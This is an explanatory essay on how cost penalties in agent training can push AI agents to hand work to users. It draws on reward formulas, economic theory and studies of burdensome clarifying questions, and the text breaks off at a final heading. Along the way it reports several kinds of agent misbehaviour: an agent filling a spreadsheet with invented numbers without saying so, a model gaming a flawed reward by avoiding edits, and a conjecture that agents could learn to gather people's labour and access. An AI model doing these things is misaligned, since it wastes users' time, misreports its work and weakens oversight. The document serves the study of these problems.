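# AI agents that shift the cost of a task onto users and human collaborators

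## What does it mean for an agent to shift costs onto people?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a command line or a browser. Developers usually record the resources an agent uses, such as the text it reads and writes, the tools it calls and the time it runs. They often leave out the time people spend answering the agent's questions, carrying out steps for it and checking the result. An agent shifts costs when it passes work to a person in a way that improves the record but makes the task go worse overall.

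For example, in an invented but ordinary coding session, a programmer asks an agent to find out why a web shop's payment test fails. The agent reads some of the code, then asks the programmer to run the test suite and paste in the log. The programmer opens a terminal, waits four minutes for the tests to finish and copies two hundred lines. Next, the agent asks for permission to sign up for a testing service at $15 a month. The programmer looks up what the service does and agrees. Finally, the agent gives directions to a settings page at the payment company, where the programmer logs in, clicks through three screens and turns on a notification. The agent edits one file, and the test passes.

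Little of this is recorded in the agent's ledger, meaning the costs that training or evaluation counts against the agent. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) divides a coding agent's bill into tokens, the small chunks of text by which providers meter a model's input and output, and tool fees, which are zero for tools that run on the user's own machine. Under that scheme, the ledger includes the tokens in the agent's messages and in the pasted log. It may also include the $15, depending on whether anyone treats a charge to the user's card as the agent's expense. It leaves out the waiting, the copying, the reading up on the service and the three screens. If the agent had run the tests itself, the ledger would have included a tool call and four minutes of run time. Because the programmer typed the command, it includes neither, even though the same tests ran on the same machine for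 just as long.

Each of these requests is a handoff, a point at which the agent passes a step, a question or a decision to a person. Running the tests and changing the setting are manual steps. The request to pay for a service is an approval prompt, which asks a person to permit a specific action before it happens. Asking which currencies the shop accepts would have been a question. Any of these handoffs may also be an avoidable request, one whose answer the agent already has or could get with its own tools. The request for the log was avoidable, assuming the agent had a working command line, but changing the setting required a login that only the programmer had.

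### Why developers charge agents for their costs

Many agents learn through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes behaviour from high-scoring attempts more likely. A cost penalty is an amount the developer subtracts from this reward for each unit of cost counted against the agent. The simplest kind, which *Translate-R1* (2026) calls a flat penalty, subtracts a fixed amount for every tool call, whatever the outcome. If success earns 1 and each call costs 0.05, a success with six calls scores 0.70 and a success with two calls scores 0.90.

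Real reward schemes have more parts. *RetroAgent* (2026) trains a model to plan chemical syntheses by working backwards from a target molecule to available ingredients. A complete plan scores 1.0, minus one deduction for heavy use of the search budget and another for long chains of reactions. Each turn with a tool error or no valid tool call deducts a further 0.05. An attempt that finds no complete plan scores −1.0. An attempt that never makes a valid tool call scores −1.5, which discourages the model from not using its tools.

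The main motive for such penalties is money. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out that a tool call's output stays in the model's working text and the model processes it again on every later turn, so the call costs more than its own fee. In a 40-turn task, the model processes the log from a call on turn 3 again on each of the 37 turns that follow. Cutting calls that contribute little therefore saves a lot of computing and gets the user an answer sooner.

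Developers can also cut tool use too far. When *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) halved its target for tool costs from 8 to 4, accuracy fell by 3.14 points because the agent did less cross-checking. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can produce agents that avoid tools altogether, and *CARE-PO* reports a comparison model that drifted towards making no tool calls partway through training. An agent that is talking with a person can also avoid a tool call by asking that person for help.

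Some safety researchers have a further reason to penalise agents for the resources they use. The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that capable agents will tend to gather power and resources, because extra time or computing power raises the chance of reaching the goal, and it develops a penalty on side effects to restrain them. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests that models able to detect excess power could help penalise other models for seeking it. A later design, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), ranks low impact strictly above task reward, so that better performance on the task cannot make up for a larger impact.

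These proposals penalize power or impact, which are much harder to measure than tokens, and a plain cost penalty is at best a crude approximation of them. A person's labour is also a resource, but the cost penalty does not count it, so an agent can acquire a lot of it without being penalized.

### Cost shifting and appropriate deferral

Whether a handoff shifts costs depends on its effect on the whole task. The human effort cost of a handoff is the time, attention and money that a person spends because of it, including waiting, checking and repair. Write V for the value of the finished task, A for the agent's costs and H for the human effort cost, all in the same unit. The joint cost is A + H, and the outcome net of joint cost is

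V − (A + H).

A handoff is cost shifting when, compared with the agent doing the step itself, it lowers both the total on the agent's ledger and V − (A + H). Both conditions are necessary. A muddled question that uses extra tokens and wastes the user's afternoon is a bad question, but it isn't cost shifting because it doesn't lower the ledger total.

Suppose, using made-up prices, that the agent would have spent $0.40 running the tests and reading the log while the programmer worked on something else. If it asks the programmer instead, it spends $0.10 and the programmer loses six minutes, worth $6 at $60 an hour. The test result is the same either way, so V does not change. The ledger shows a saving of $0.30, but the joint cost rises from $0.40 to $6.10.

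A handoff is appropriate deferral when the person has information, authority or access that the agent lacks, or can do the step better at lower joint cost. The settings page qualifies because the agent has no login. Without the handoff, the test would keep failing unless the agent found a way around the login, which nobody should want. The approval prompt also qualifies, because the programmer has authority over their own money.

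V has to include whatever a person's involvement protects. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts interaction with users as a safety measure because it lets them monitor the agent. According to the paper, users may come to prefer more autonomous agents as reliability improves, but developers may want to keep some of the interaction for monitoring. An interruption that seems useless when all goes well can be worth keeping because it gives the user a chance to stop the agent when it is about to delete the wrong database.

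Economists described cost shifting by firms long before AI agents existed. Berger (2013), in *The Making of the Institutional Theory of Social Costs*, traces the idea to John Maurice Clark, who observed that supporting a worker costs society the same whether or not the worker has a job. A firm that lays people off in a slump removes their wages from its books, but the workers or the public still have to pay for their upkeep. K. William Kapp built a general theory on this in *The Social Costs of Private Enterprise* (1950), which defined social costs as the part of production costs that businesses shift to society to increase their profits. His examples included pollution and workplace accidents. The agent's ledger corresponds to the firm's private books. Kapp, however, would have rejected the net-cost test used here. Neves (2016), in *What Happened to Kapp's Theory of Social Costs?*, explains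 that Kapp thought it irrelevant whether the harm exceeded the gain, because shifting it violated the rights of those who bore it. On that view, some handoffs that lower the joint cost would still wrong the person who does the work. Clark, reviewing Kapp's book, worried instead that it blamed private enterprise for costs that modern production would bring under any system. The same caution applies to agents, since a user who hasn't decided what a program should do will have to spend time deciding, whoever writes the code.

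The analogy fails on intent. Exploring Economics' *The Social Costs of Business Enterprise*, an introduction to the book under its later title, describes Kapp's social costs as intentional. An agent can shift costs without intending to exploit anyone, and it can defer appropriately without a considerate motive, because both definitions compare outcomes. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reward. If asking the user to run the tests tends to precede successes that use little compute, the habit can grow even if the model represents nothing about the user's time and the developer only wanted a smaller computing bill.

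### What an incomplete ledger looks like

Costs left out of a comparison can matter a great deal. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 freelancers with four agent set-ups on 16 office tasks, such as analysing data, matching invoices and designing a web page. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $0.94 per task with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, or 96.2% and 90.4% less than the freelancers.

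Those averages cover every task, including the ones the agents got wrong. The freelancers' success rate was 84.6%, against 34.5% and 50.3% for the two versions of OpenHands, as measured by programs that checked the work at several points. Dividing cost by success rate roughly corrects for this, giving about $29 for the freelancers and $2.70 and $4.80 for the agents. The agents are still far cheaper, but this correction assumes that someone already knows which results are wrong, and finding out can be laborious. One agent that could not read scanned bills filled a spreadsheet with plausible invented numbers and gave no sign that it had. To catch the error, a person has to check the spreadsheet against the bills.

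Wang and colleagues add that people may still need to verify agents' work, but their cost figures don't include this checking. The $24.79 figure for freelancers also leaves out the time the client spends briefing them and reviewing their work. The comparison therefore depends on how much more supervision an agent needs than a freelancer does. At $50 an hour, about 27 minutes of extra checking and repair per task would cancel the entire saving from using the more expensive version of OpenHands. Many tasks will need less than that, so the saving may well be real, but its size can't be determined from the published figures. Wang and colleagues also estimated costs only for OpenHands, leaving out Manus, a commercial agent in the same study. Supervision time matters most for Manus because it checked with users more often than the other agents did.

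The study also gives a good example of appropriate deferral. Manus failed a data analysis task because it could not navigate the file directory. In a second run, a person collected the files first, and the agent then produced a correct spreadsheet, completing the analysis 68.7% faster than a person working alone. Handing over even a routine chore like this was reasonable because the agent had tried it and failed, and a few minutes of a person's help let it finish the task.

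### What a full ledger would hold

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, list five resources that a software change consumes: tokens, computing, tools, elapsed time and human attention. In their account, attention covers clarifying the request, reviewing and integrating the work, handling exceptions and accepting responsibility for the remaining risk. They advise against counting only total hours, because five short interruptions can disrupt a morning more than one long one. They suggest also tracking how often people switch context and how long they take to resume their work.

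The time users spend waiting can be the largest cost. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) priced this time at the average wage across all occupations, which raised the mean cost of a solved programming task from $1.24 to $4.62 for one model at its highest effort setting. A user who does other work while waiting loses less.

An agent can also shift costs onto people through mistakes that surface later. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulated mixed teams of developers and agents and counted the cost of salaries, tokens and bugs that reached customers. The simulated developers had less time for coding because they also had to monitor agents, review design proposals and take over work that agents could not finish. In most scenarios, the teams spent more on developers than on agents, and escaped bugs cost more than either. The simulation used assumed prices,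 but its results suggest that an estimate that leaves out repair may miss the largest cost.

Access is a less obvious cost. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), users of OpenClaw, an agent that works while its user is away, described the permissions they had granted it as a cost they already bore, even when everything worked as intended.

| Resource | In the coding session | Would it reach the agent's ledger? |
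|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The agent's messages and the pasted log | Yes |
| Computing | The test run | Only if the agent starts it |
| Tools and services | The $15 subscription | Depends on who pays |
| Elapsed time | Four minutes of tests, plus the programmer's delays in replying | Sometimes, as run time |
| Human attention | Copying the log, judging the purchase, changing the setting | No |
| Later repair | Undoing a wrong setting weeks afterwards | Rarely |
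| Access granted | A new service connected to the shop | No |

Some evaluations have begun to fill in the human rows. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with users, reports the number of user interactions beside the dollar cost of each task, and finds that agents that ask more do not reliably do better. But a count of interactions gives the same weight to a one-word answer and a twenty-minute errand. Adding the rows into a single joint cost requires a price for people's time, and Wang and Liu recommend keeping the costs separate where no sensible common unit exists. The exact price does not always matter. In the test-run example, the handoff would break even only if the programmer's time were worth $3 an hour.

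## How can a penalty on the agent's own costs reward handing work over?

A cost penalty lowers the agent's reward during training when the agent does work itself, but not when a person does it. If either could do a step, the agent may earn a higher reward by handing it over, even if the person takes longer and does it slightly worse. Whether this happens depends on how heavily the penalty is weighted against success.

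### The agent's gain and the joint gain

Suppose an agent reaches a step that it could do itself or hand to a person. Let V be the value of succeeding at the whole task. The chance of success is pS if the agent does the step and pH if it hands the step over. The agent's own cost is cS if it does the step and cH if it doesn't, and the handoff has a human effort cost of h. Training subtracts w, the penalty weight, from the reward for each dollar of the agent's own cost. There is no penalty when w is 0, and the penalty equals the agent's own cost when w is 1.

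The agent's expected reward is V·pS − w·cS if it does the step and V·pH − w·cH if it hands the step over. The difference is the agent's gain from a handoff:

V(pH − pS) + w(cS − cH).

The joint gain counts the agent's costs at their real price and includes the person's effort:

V(pH − pS) + (cS − cH) − h.

A handoff is cost shifting if it lowers the agent's own cost but has a negative joint gain. Training encourages such a handoff whenever the agent's gain is positive.

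For example, suppose success is worth $5. If the agent does the step, it spends $0.40 and the task succeeds 95% of the time. If a person does it, the agent spends $0.02 on the request and the person spends three minutes, worth $2 at $40 an hour. The task then succeeds 90% of the time.

| | Agent does the step | Agent hands it over |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of success | $4.75 | $4.50 |
| Agent's own cost | $0.40 | $0.02 |
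| Human effort cost | $0 | $2.00 |
| Agent's reward with no penalty | $4.75 | $4.50 |
| Agent's reward at w = 1 | $4.35 | $4.48 |
| Outcome net of joint cost | $4.35 | $2.48 |

With no penalty, the agent does the step, because doing so earns $0.25 more than handing it over. Each unit of w shifts the difference by $0.38 in favor of the handoff, so the agent starts handing the step over when w exceeds about 0.66 (0.25 ÷ 0.38). At w = 1 the agent gains $0.13 by handing the step over, but the joint result is $1.87 worse. A developer who chose that weight would price computing correctly but still train the agent to make the wrong choice, because the two formulas differ by exactly h, the cost that the reward leaves out.

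Handing a step over raises the agent's reward when w exceeds V(pS − pH)/(cS − cH), a threshold that varies from task to task. If success were worth $50, w would have to exceed 6.6. If the person did the step as reliably as the agent, any penalty would favour a handoff. The risk is therefore greatest for routine steps such as running a command or fetching a file, which people do about as well as agents. Under a flat penalty of 0.05 per tool call, with success worth 1, handing over a step that would have taken six calls raises the reward unless it lowers the chance of success by 30 percentage points or more.

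The penalty can also encourage a handoff that lowers the total cost. Suppose the person could answer from memory in ten seconds, at a human effort cost of $0.11, and success were equally likely either way. The handoff would save $0.27 overall, but without the penalty the agent would have no reason to prefer it.

The incentive in the main example is also weak. The agent gains $0.13 by imposing $2 of effort on the person, so a penalty of even 7% of that $2 would reverse its choice. Other parts of training, such as a score for how pleasant the agent is to work with, might unintentionally add a penalty that large.

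### Free help and charged effort

The agent's gain from handing work over has two terms. The first, V(pH − pS), rewards any handoff that makes success more likely, however much work it gives the person, because the agent isn't penalized for the person's effort. The second, w(cS − cH), comes from the penalty on the agent's own effort and rewards it for doing less itself.

An agent can shift costs even without a penalty on its own costs if help is free to it. Suppose the agent succeeds alone only 80% of the time and the other figures stay the same. With the penalty removed (w = 0), it still gains $0.50 by handing the step over, while the joint result is $1.12 worse.

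The penalty on the agent's own effort matters most when the person is no better at the step than the agent. If using a person's help carries no penalty, that alone may explain why an agent hands over steps it does badly, but it probably isn't enough to explain why an agent hands over steps it does well. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to train otherwise identical agents with and without the effort penalty and give both the same helper.

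### What training must contain

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the agent tries. To learn to hand work over, the agent therefore needs a way to make requests, such as a tool for asking questions or the option of ending its turn with a question. A person or a simulated user (a language model playing the person) must then comply. The reward must also credit success no matter who did the work, as it does when it checks only whether the tests pass or the answer is correct.

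Many training environments give the agent nobody to ask. In *SlimSearcher*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a web-research agent with five tools, none of which can contact a person: web search, academic paper search, a page reader, a Python interpreter and a file reader. If an agent asks for help in such an environment, it gets no useful reply, and the attempt fails unless the agent carries on alone.

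If every request ends in failure, pH is zero. With the figures above, a handoff then loses $4.75 in expected value to save $0.38 in effort, so it would score higher than working alone only if w exceeded 12.5. At that weight, giving up at once would score even higher. Training without a responder therefore teaches the agent never to ask, even when only the user knows the password or what the program is supposed to do. The agent may then guess wrong and leave the user to repair the result.

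Filling this gap is difficult. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the user as the hardest part of a coding environment to simulate. Their company, Cursor, makes a code editor and a coding model called Composer. To avoid the problem, it also trains Composer on the reactions of real users, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of the reward depended on its edits and code it had not written could not lower its score. Editing rates would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward. This incentive differs from a computing charge, but it shows that training on real users can reinforce a handoff when the reward is flawed.

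### What theory predicts about unmeasured costs

Rewards that cover only part of what people value are a general problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people drafting contracts, who cannot write everything they want into enforceable terms. Economists and AI researchers have formally studied what happens to the goals that contracts and rewards leave out.

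*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they could measure output and pay for it. In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees noisy measures of some of them and pays a wage that rises linearly with those measures. When effort on one task makes effort on another harder, paying for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one.

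With one measured and one unmeasured task, whether the employer should pay for the measured one depends on the sign of

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much more tiring extra effort on one task makes further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much more tiring extra effort on the unmeasured task makes further effort on that same task. The second term is the value lost on the unmeasured task when pay for the measured task draws effort away from it. If the second term is larger than the first, the employer is better off discouraging the measured task, even though it is useful.

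Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a home renovation. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If a job done without any of these is worthless, the best contract has no bonus for timeliness, because any bonus would lead the builder to put all effort into speed. Under a fixed wage, the builder still works up to the point where work becomes unpleasant and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks.

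For an AI agent, saving computing corresponds to finishing on time, and care with the user's time is the part that isn't measured. The model suggests that the penalty should be weak wherever an agent can save computing by using people's time. This is consistent with the worked example, where the agent does the step itself whenever the penalty's weight is below 0.66.

The stronger conclusion, that the penalty should be zero, depends on two assumptions that fit agents less well. The first is that work is worthless without the unmeasured care, but a finished program still has value even if getting it wasted a user's afternoon. The second is that the worker will do some work without extra pay. Models don't tire of work as people do, although earlier training might give them considerate habits that play a similar role. Dropping the penalty can also make agents wasteful. Xie and colleagues report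 that their agent answered one question with 22 tool calls, while MiroThinker, another web agent, used 288 to reach the same answer. They attribute this kind of waste to training that rewards only correct answers.

Employers can also use rules instead of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a firm should restrict personal business at work most tightly when it cannot easily measure how well employees do their jobs. A developer could similarly forbid an agent from asking people to do anything it can do with its own tools, and would then not need to set a penalty for every minute of their time.

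Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI. They use λ, a number between 0 and 1, for how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. An aspect of quality outside the evaluation keeps only a fraction 1 − λ of its proper weight. They prove that the agent's overall division of effort will then be worse than the ideal, with too little effort going to the unevaluated aspects. The loss may still be small. If the reward gives success and computing their correct weights, the agent in the worked example stops shifting costs once λ falls below about 0.93, because it then gives enough weight to the person's $2.

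The second result is that evaluation tends to cover a smaller share of what matters as an agent gains tools. Tools interact, so the number of things that can go well or badly grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, while spending on evaluation usually grows more slowly. If a tenth of all pairs of tools interact and the developer can run one check per tool, the evaluation covers at most 69% of what matters with ten tools and 17% with a hundred. An agent that can send email, book meetings and post in team chats has many ways to use people's time, and a developer may track few of them.

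In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot that maximises a score based on only some of the attributes of the world that a person values. Limited resources force trade-offs between these attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if unlimited optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the score. Applied to agents, this means that if the score omits people's free time, optimisation will keep using up that time as long as another minute improves the score at all.

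Another theorem gives conditions under which the person's total utility falls below any given level. The omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. The person may benefit at first, as in an example about content recommendation where overall utility rises and then falls as the system keeps optimising two of the four things people value. A cost penalty could likewise trim waste at first and shift costs onto people only when it becomes strong.

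These conditions are hard to meet in a single coding session. A user who has lost an afternoon can limit the damage by closing the program, and after a few requests there may be nothing left to hand over. Real training also stops far short of unlimited optimisation. The theorems are therefore better evidence of which way optimisation pushes an agent than of how much harm results.

### Token and tool penalties in current training

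DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, describes one such penalty in its report on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. For a response with ℓ reasoning tokens, training subtracts

min{Cmax, k(b) · ℓ/L},

where L is a reference length and Cmax caps the deduction. The number b is an effort level from 1 to 100 that appears in the model's instructions. The coefficient k(b) shrinks exponentially as b rises, so a request for low effort brings a heavy penalty and a request for high effort a light one. In DeepSeek's simplified account, the best strategy is to keep reasoning until the gain in the chance of success from one more token equals its charge, k(b)/L.

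On MathArena Apex 2025, a set of hard competition problems, raising the trained model's effort level from 25 to 100 lengthened its average response from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens and raised its accuracy from 25.3% to 65.6%. DeepSeek applies the same penalty to agent tasks with many steps. It penalises only reasoning, so asking the user a question that saved 5,000 tokens of reasoning would raise the reward if the answer was just as useful. The incentive to ask would be strongest at low effort, at least until the deduction reaches its cap. Researchers could test for this by running the model at several effort levels with a user available and counting its avoidable requests.

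*FrogNano* (2026) trains a small coding model with a penalty on the number of tokens the agent writes, including messages and tool calls but not tool outputs. A successful attempt earns the full reward of 1 if it uses up to N tokens. Beyond that, an attempt of n tokens earns 1 − α ln(n/N), where α sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty applies only to successes, the agent can't gain reward by failing in fewer tokens. This does little to prevent cost shifting, because a task completed with a person's labour also counts as a success. In the worked example, penalising only successes moves the tipping point from 0.66 to 0.69.

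Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a broader charge. The penalty combines thinking, tool calls, tool output, final messages and the number of turns into one weighted total, x, and subtracts

((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where k and q set the shape of the curve. The charge rises steeply at first and then more slowly. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, values chosen here for illustration, cutting 7 units of effort from a run of 15 saves 2.0, but cutting 7 from a run of 399 saves only 0.35. Any incentive to hand work over would therefore be greatest on short, easy tasks, where the agent needs the least help. The list has no entry for the user's time or messages. If the agent runs the tests, it pays for the log as tool output, but if the user pastes in the same log, no item on the list covers it.

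Other schemes compare attempts with one another. *LightSearcher* (2025) records the fewest tool calls that have led to a good answer and lowers the reward as an attempt exceeds that number. Xie and colleagues do something similar within each batch of eight attempts at a question. If C is an attempt's number of tool calls and Cmin the fewest in any correct attempt, its excess is δ = (C − Cmin)/Cmin, and its tool score is

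2e^(−δ) / (1 + e^(−δ)).

Under a relative penalty, a single handoff could lower the scores of the other successful attempts. Suppose seven attempts succeed with six calls each, while an eighth succeeds with one call because a person did the rest. The eighth attempt would lower the tool scores of the other seven from 1 to about 0.01. This could not happen in Xie and colleagues' experiment because their agent had nobody to ask, but it could if a helpful simulated user were added to the same scheme.

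Their method also rescales rewards by how much they vary within the batch. When all eight attempts succeed, they differ only in cost, so rescaling can turn even a $0.13 advantage into a strong training signal. *FrogNano* avoids this by discarding any batch whose attempts all had the same result before the length penalty was applied.

| Source | What the penalty charges for | How the charge grows |
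|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reasoning tokens | In proportion to length, up to a cap |
| *FrogNano* | All tokens the agent writes | Logarithmically beyond a free allowance, for successes only |
| *Composer 2 Technical Report* | Tokens, tool output, tool calls and turns | Steeply at first, then more slowly |
| *LightSearcher* | Tool calls | With calls above the fewest that succeeded |
| Xie and colleagues | Tool calls and tokens | With the excess over the most economical correct attempts |

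### Does charging for one resource increase the use of another?

Xie and colleagues added the token penalty because they expected a model penalized only for tool calls to make up for fewer lookups by writing more tokens. They multiplied the tool score by a token score built in the same way. People's time would be another unpenalized resource if the agent could use it.

Their experiments do not measure this displacement, which would require removing only the token score and keeping the tool score. One comparison removes the adaptive scoring altogether, and both tool calls and token use rise. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the average rose from 19.5 to 31.1 rounds of tool calls and from about 11,500 to 13,800 tokens.

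Another comparison removed the requirement that the answer be correct. On GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, training cut tool use, the penalized action, from 20.13 rounds per question to 0.07, and accuracy fell from 69.9% to 13.6%. Token use fell by only 41%, but the remaining tokens were a poor substitute for searching.

The main results contain a weaker hint. On XBench-DeepSearch, a web-search test, the reinforcement learning stage cut one version's tool use by 42% but its tokens by only 5%, with slightly higher accuracy. Tokens per round therefore rose from about 500 to about 830. The model may have replaced some searches with reasoning, or it may have dropped the searches that needed the least reasoning.

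The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes another possible case, in which the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments during training. Cursor does not attribute this behaviour to its penalty, which covers both thinking and the text of tool calls, through which an agent writes code. Moving reasoning into comments would therefore do little to reduce the penalty unless thinking carried a higher weight.

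Xie and colleagues also give every tool call the same weight and acknowledge that this ignores differences in price and delay. If their agent had been able to contact a person through a tool call, sending that person on a twenty-minute errand would have carried the same penalty as a web search.

### Could the penalty encourage agents to gather people's labour?

A cost penalty could partly backfire as a restraint on resource-gathering. It gives an agent less reason to acquire computing power, but it also makes people's labour more attractive by comparison, so the agent could seek that instead.

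People can also supply things that computing cannot, such as passwords, bank cards, legal authority and physical access. A user who runs commands at an agent's request lends it some of their access. Training that repeatedly rewarded an agent for getting people to cooperate could teach it a skill useful for almost any goal, including bad ones. This is a conjecture, and it depends on training with people or simulated users who comply. Even so, a lower computing bill is poor evidence that an agent has become less inclined to gather resources.

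Requests for help have the advantage of being visible, whereas a user might never notice an agent acquiring extra computing power. But users can't tell from a request what the agent could have done instead. A request for three minutes of help looks much the same whether the agent lacks access to a file or could have fetched it for 40 cents. Only a company that collects the records can see the total burden across thousands of users.

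People can also refuse, but how much this discourages an agent from asking depends on what happens next. In the worked example at w = 1, if the agent does the step itself after a refusal, the refused request costs it only $0.02, so asking still pays unless people refuse about 87% of the time or more. If a refusal makes the whole task fail, a refusal rate of 3% is enough to make asking unprofitable. Training with simulated users who sometimes refuse may therefore do little to discourage avoidable requests if the agent can carry on afterwards. Making the task fail after a refusal would discourage necessary requests as well.

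The strongest reply is that an agent that depends on people keeps them involved. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer some support for this by showing that even an incomplete score can produce steady improvement if a person regularly reviews the results and can change the score or switch the robot off. The robot must also use resources efficiently and change the world slowly compared with the person's reactions. Cursor followed this pattern with Composer when it saw editing rates change and revised the reward. Individual users, however, could not revise the reward and could only refuse, complain or stop using the product.

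Involving people also protects them only if it gives them a say in decisions that matter, such as whether to delete a database. Copying a test log usually doesn't, and it takes attention they could have used to check the agent's work. A cost penalty rewards the agent for handing over the steps that save the most computing, which may not be the ones that most need a person's judgement.

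## Do agents learn to lean on people when human effort is free?

Agents sometimes learn to lean on people when training doesn't penalize it. In the most direct test, a coding agent trained with no penalty for questioning a simulated user asked increasingly burdensome questions, while a version that lost reward for such questions did not. On a research task, the questions did not become more burdensome. In another study, training made agents check with their users less, although checking carried no penalty. All of these experiments change the penalty or reward for using a person's help. The other pressure from the previous section, the penalty on the agent's own resource use, remains untested.

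### Charging for burdensome questions

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model with 36 billion parameters to work with simulated users. In its training environment, UserVille, a language model strips most of the detail from precisely worded tasks, cutting the average coding task from 194 words to 11. The agent sees the short version, while GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, plays a user who knows the full version and answers questions. The coding task is to find the functions in a program that need changing, and the research task is to answer an obscure question by searching a collection of documents.

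Some questions are worth asking in this set-up. On the coding task, agents with nobody to ask scored 64.5 out of 100 with the precise wording and 44.1 with the vague wording. Sun and colleagues therefore base the penalty for each question on the effort it demands of the user. The simulated user sorts each question into one of three classes.

| Effort | What the question demands of the user | Effect on the reward |
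|---|---|---|
| Low | Repeating something in the full task description | +0.05 if all the agent's questions are of this kind |
| Medium | Thinking about something outside the description, then replying "I don't know" | −0.1 per question |
| High | Extra work, such as reading documentation or exploring the code | −0.5 per question |

Training adds these amounts to a task reward of up to 1 and a reward for respecting the user's preferences, such as being asked one question at a time. It then limits the total to between 0 and 1. An agent that fails the task completely therefore loses almost no reward by sending the user to read documentation.

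To compare versions of the agent, Sun and colleagues measured the share of sessions that required only low effort from the user. They classified each session by its most demanding question. They also counted a session as high-effort if the agent answered a vague request incorrectly without asking anything, because the user then has to find and correct the mistake.

| Version of the agent | Coding: low-effort sessions | Coding: task score | Research: low-effort sessions | Research: task score |
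|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.7 | 38.6 | 37.6 | 18.2 |
| Task, effort and preference rewards | 75.6 | 56.3 | 47.7 | 26.6 |
| Task and preference rewards | 37.8 | 53.4 | 44.8 | 23.0 |
| Task and effort rewards | 87.2 | 55.5 | 47.4 | 26.6 |
| Task reward only | 42.5 | 56.8 | 39.6 | 25.5 |

On the coding task, the low-effort share rose from 43.7 to 75.6 with all three rewards and fell to 37.8 without the effort reward. With the effort reward, the agent went from asking 0.5 questions per session to 1.2, and most of the added questions were low-effort. Without it, the number of medium- and high-effort questions kept increasing, and Sun and colleagues describe that agent as "lazy and unfocused".

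The evidence that the effort reward helps is much stronger than the evidence that leaving it out does harm. Adding it raised the low-effort share by about 38 points with the preference reward in place and by about 45 points without it. When the agent was trained without the effort reward but with the preference reward, the share fell only 6 points below its starting level. The preference reward covers some simulated users who want at least three questions and others who want none, so its effect on the agent's habits is hard to predict. With the task reward alone, the share fell by just 1.3 points.

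Free questions didn't improve the agent's performance either. It scored 53.4 on the coding task without the effort reward and 56.3 with it. Sun and colleagues suggest that the agent asked low-quality questions instead of dealing with what was blocking it. This looks more like carelessness with the user's time than like the agent benefiting from handing its work to the user. It was cost shifting only if the questions also saved the agent tokens or tool calls, which the published comparison doesn't cover.

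Penalizing questions can also suppress useful ones. In preliminary runs, an agent with no penalty and no bonus asked an average of 4.65 questions, of which 2.39 were good. The penalty alone cut this to 0.81 questions, of which 0.72 were good, so it removed nearly all the bad questions but also about 70% of the good ones. Adding the bonus raised the number of good questions to 1.02.

On the research task, the low-effort share rose in every version, including the two without an effort reward. This may be partly because Sun and colleagues count a wrong answer without a question as high-effort, so an agent that often gets the answer wrong can improve its score just by asking an easy question first. The fully trained agent asked at least one question in 85% of vague research sessions, up from 51%.

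The share of low-effort sessions also depends on which model plays the user. The same trained coding agent had 89.5% low-effort sessions when GPT-5 replaced GPT-5-Nano as the user, and 74.9% when GPT-4o did. This doesn't undermine comparisons that use the same simulated user throughout, but it makes small differences hard to interpret.

### What happened with real programmers

Sun and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience to fix software problems with one of three agents: the fully trained one, the same model before training, or GPT-5. The trained agent's average overall rating was 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. It asked questions in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for the other agents, and participants judged that it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of cases.

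However, the trained agent asked people more high-effort questions than the other agents did, even though training had penalized such questions and it had rarely asked them in simulation. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the difference between simulated and real effort. Some participants complained that the questions were too general or too numerous, and that the agent repeated itself when they couldn't supply a detail. The extra questions also did little to improve success, since the trained agent resolved 71% of the problems and the untrained one 70%.

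The participants had an easier time than most users would. They could see the full problem description and a correct fix, and they earned $5 for a task of about ten minutes. Someone with a deadline and no correct fix to consult might have less patience. Nobody in the study worked with an agent trained without the effort reward, so the results can't show whether the reward saved real people any work.

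### Making a person take over

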